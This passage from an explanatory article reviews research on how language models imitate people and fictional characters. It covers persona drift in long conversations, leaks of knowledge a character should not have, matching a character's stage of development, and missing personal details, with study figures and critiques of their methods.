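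Holding a new 100-round conversation before every test question would have cost too much, so the researchers saved each conversation and cut it at ten evenly spaced points, from no conversation to the full length. They asked the same test questions at each point, so any change in the answers had to come from the preceding conversation. An LLM judge also rated the replies within the conversations from 1 to 5 for knowledge, style and staying in character.

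All three ratings fell as the conversations went on, and they fell further when the user set tasks. The models' personality scores moved away from the characters' scores and towards those of the same models with no character to play. By the end, a program found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished models playing a character from models without one. After 102 rounds, Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, answered a question about drugs by calling itself an AI assistant. Larger models also drifted, but less.

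The researchers suggest that a growing conversation dilutes the influence of the character description, even though the description stayed in the prompt and the longest conversation fitted within the models' context limits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) may help explain why tasks make drift worse. It tracked models' internal activity in conversations where they had no assigned character. Talk about coding and writing kept them close to their default assistant character, while talk about therapy and philosophy moved them away from it. Asking Joan for a recipe may likewise move the model towards that default.

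Few real chats reach 100 rounds, but drift also appears in shorter ones. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four judge models filled in a clinical questionnaire about the student's symptoms. The researchers compared three remedies with doing nothing:

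- repeating the full description, which cut the rate of drift by 35% to 38%
- a two-sentence reminder to stay in character, which cut it by 22% to 27%
- a short instruction from a monitoring model, which named the behaviours to show more or less and cut drift by 87%

None of the interventions removed drift entirely, and waiting until drift appeared worked no better than intervening on a fixed schedule. The 87% figure probably overstates the benefit, because the monitoring model received results from the same questionnaire that the researchers used to measure success. The monitoring model also used the student's behaviour in the first four turns as its target, so the method can keep an imitation consistent but can't correct one that was wrong from the start.

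A developer could easily repeat Joan's profile every few exchanges. None of these studies tested whether repeating samples of a person's dialogue would work better. Training can also help, since the OSPD model drifted less than one with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Knowing too much

A model is trained on far more text than almost anyone it might imitate has read, so Character-LLM's training included protective scenes. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail to detect the limits of a character's knowledge or detect them and answer anyway.

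Six models played 40 real and fictional characters. One question asked whether the character had heard of something from outside their time or world, and the right answer was no. A separate multiple-choice question asked for a fact about the same thing, and the right choice was to decline. For example, a model playing Socrates might deny having heard of the telephone but choose its correct inventor in the multiple-choice question.

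GPT-5.5 got the first kind of question right 86.9% of the time and the second only 45.2%. In 50.3% of pairs, it recognised that the person couldn't know the answer but answered anyway, and in 4.5% it failed both questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better, but the corresponding figures were still 33.6% and 2.0%. The facts in these answers mostly came from the original training. In 519 cases about people and characters from other worlds, GPT-5.5 gave a correct fact after denying any knowledge of its subject, and in 510 of those it also answered correctly when it played that subject. The quiz format may encourage this behaviour, since four of the five options are answers, and the study didn't test free conversation. But a fuller description of Socrates would add little when the model already recognises what he couldn't know.

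Knowledge the character shouldn't have can also come from the prompt, because games often send the model a record of everything in a scene. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which two mechanics say in Spanish where they have hidden a mirror, and a companion then asks a character who speaks no Spanish what they said. Each scene is paired with another that differs only in the hidden object and its place. Zhang takes the share of replies that name a detail from their own scene and subtracts the share that name one from the paired scene, which cancels out lucky guesses.

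Eleven open models scored 67 points (higher is worse) for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 for speech out of earshot. Most of them answered correctly when asked, out of character, what the character could hear and understand. Most of the newest commercial models scored low, with GPT-6 Sol under 1 point and Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 36 under one way of marking what the character couldn't hear or understand. Even a good score could depend on formatting, as Gemma 4 31B went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene record.

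The reliable way to stop the leak was to withhold the information. When a program replaced each hidden event with what the character could observe, such as someone putting something away, the average leak across the open models fell from 61 points to zero. The characters still reported what they were supposed to know.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying in Character*, applied the same idea to whole novels. Their system, ReverieMem, stores each character's own view of the scenes they were in, a list of facts labeled by which characters could know them, and a set of speaking patterns for different situations. The researchers tested it on 4,386 multiple-choice questions about eight novels, some about facts the character could know and the rest about facts the character should decline to give. The combined score is a harmonic mean, so a low result on either kind of question lowers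 it sharply.

| GPT-5-mini with | Answers known facts | Declines unknown facts | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 36.4% | 38.2% | 37.2 |
| Passages retrieved from the whole book | 63.8% | 10.0% | 18.9 |
| ReverieMem | 68.1% | 81.2% | 73.3 |
| ReverieMem without the limits on who knows what | 55.0% | 49.8% | 52.6 |

Searching the whole book helped the model answer questions but nearly stopped it from declining those it should, so more source text made the imitation less faithful in that respect. Removing ReverieMem's limits on what a character can retrieve cut its combined score by 20.7 points, even though it had the same facts. But the test favours ReverieMem, because the labels that set those limits also determine which questions the character should decline. The result shows that the model can respect accurate labels, but not how well it would do with labels from another source.

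Joan's own messages carry little of this risk because she has read all of them, but descriptions by other people carry more. If Callum tells the developer that he has applied for a job in Canada and hasn't told his mother, the imitation shouldn't know about it.

### The right person at the wrong time

Joan's archive has a different problem, since it mixes the person she was ten years ago with the person she is now. *PHASE-Tree* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Chandler Bing from the television series *Friends*, who jokes about his fear of commitment early on and is happily married in later seasons. A model that has him mock commitment in a late scene gets his voice right but puts him at the wrong stage of his life.

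*ArcANE* tests for this by asking the same question at several points in a story. Language models traced 570 developments in 87 characters from 19 novels. One is Harry Potter's change from wanting to punish people to forgiving them. In one test, a former bully asks Harry for help ten years later. Harry should refuse early in the story, hesitate in the middle and accept near the end.

Six models did best when given a written account of the character's development up to the current chapter. It beat the next-best material, usually passages from the book, by 2.2 to 8.4 points out of 100. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the advantage was only 0.5 points on scenes from the novel, where a search can find the original passage, but it rose to 5.2 for new situations in the same world and 7.7 for situations outside it. An account of a different character's development did not give the same gain, so the content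 mattered as well as the format. In a further test, two of the three models did nearly as well with only the name of each development and the character's current stage, about a fortieth of the text. The same process produced both the accounts and the reference answers, which probably inflates the advantage.

PHASE-Tree is a character description that a program updates as the story proceeds. The character's name and backstory never change. Personality and speaking style change only after evidence from at least 16 episodes, but one decisive event can change a relationship. Two other parts record the events of the current scene and the character's mood. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B on main characters from *Friends*, *The Office*, *Star Trek* and the Harry Potter books. GPT-4.1 scored the model's version of the character's next line from 1 to 5 for consistency with the current profile and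 for fit with the conversation. The last column gives the line's similarity in meaning to the real one, where 1 would be identical.

| In the prompt | Fits the character | Fits the conversation | Similarity to real line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 2.33 | 3.32 | 0.27 |
| Past lines, retrieved | 2.41 | 3.29 | 0.27 |
| Fixed profile, rewritten by a model | 2.99 | 3.47 | 0.28 |
| Structured profile, fixed | 2.90 | 3.33 | 0.27 |
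| Structured profile, updated between episodes | 2.89 | 3.36 | 0.27 |
| The same, with notes on the scene and mood | 3.00 | 3.70 | 0.31 |

Giving the model past dialogue barely improved on giving it the conversation alone, while every profile in the table made its lines fit the character better. The character-fit score favours description, because the judge compares each line with a profile. Updating the profile between episodes made almost no difference, which is disappointing for a method meant to capture long-term change. The method's gain came from notes on the scene in progress, which also made the lines more similar to the real ones. With the profile converted into LoRA weights, the model scored 2.31 for character fit, no better than with no profile, which the researchers attribute to detail lost in compression.

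An imitation of Joan therefore needs to represent her at a particular time. The dates on her messages would let a developer write one profile of her before her husband's death and another after it, and use whichever fits the moment.

### Details nobody recorded

Even an up-to-date profile may omit a fact that a decision depends on. *Is He Extroverted?* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects 300 questions from three American sitcoms in which one character asks another to make a choice, such as whether to form a band together. For each question, annotators knew only the conversation so far and the second character's age, gender and relationship to the first. They listed up to five further details that could change the answer, and settled on an average of 3.5 per question.

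The annotators' details differed in kind from the models'. Relationships made up 25% of the annotators' details but only 5% of GPT-4.1's, while goals made up 4% of the annotators', 11% of GPT-4.1's and 21% of Llama 3.1 70B's. GPT-4.1 as judge rated its own details as more influential than the annotators', but this is weak evidence because it was judging its own work. The annotators didn't fully agree with each other either, with about 59% of each person's list overlapping with the others'.

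This may explain some of the disappointing results from large datasets, since 500 survey answers can still miss the detail that the answer to a new question depends on. Joan's decision about the colleague of twenty years who faked a safety check may depend on whether he once covered for her, whether a pupil could have been hurt, and how close he is to retirement. Her five-line profile mentions none of these, and a thousand more exchanges with pupils about late homework might not either.

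Su and colleagues propose that a model should identify the details it is missing for each question and ask the person for them. They haven't yet tested whether the answers make the imitation more accurate. The method also requires someone who can supply those details, so it could be used for Joan but not for Socrates.
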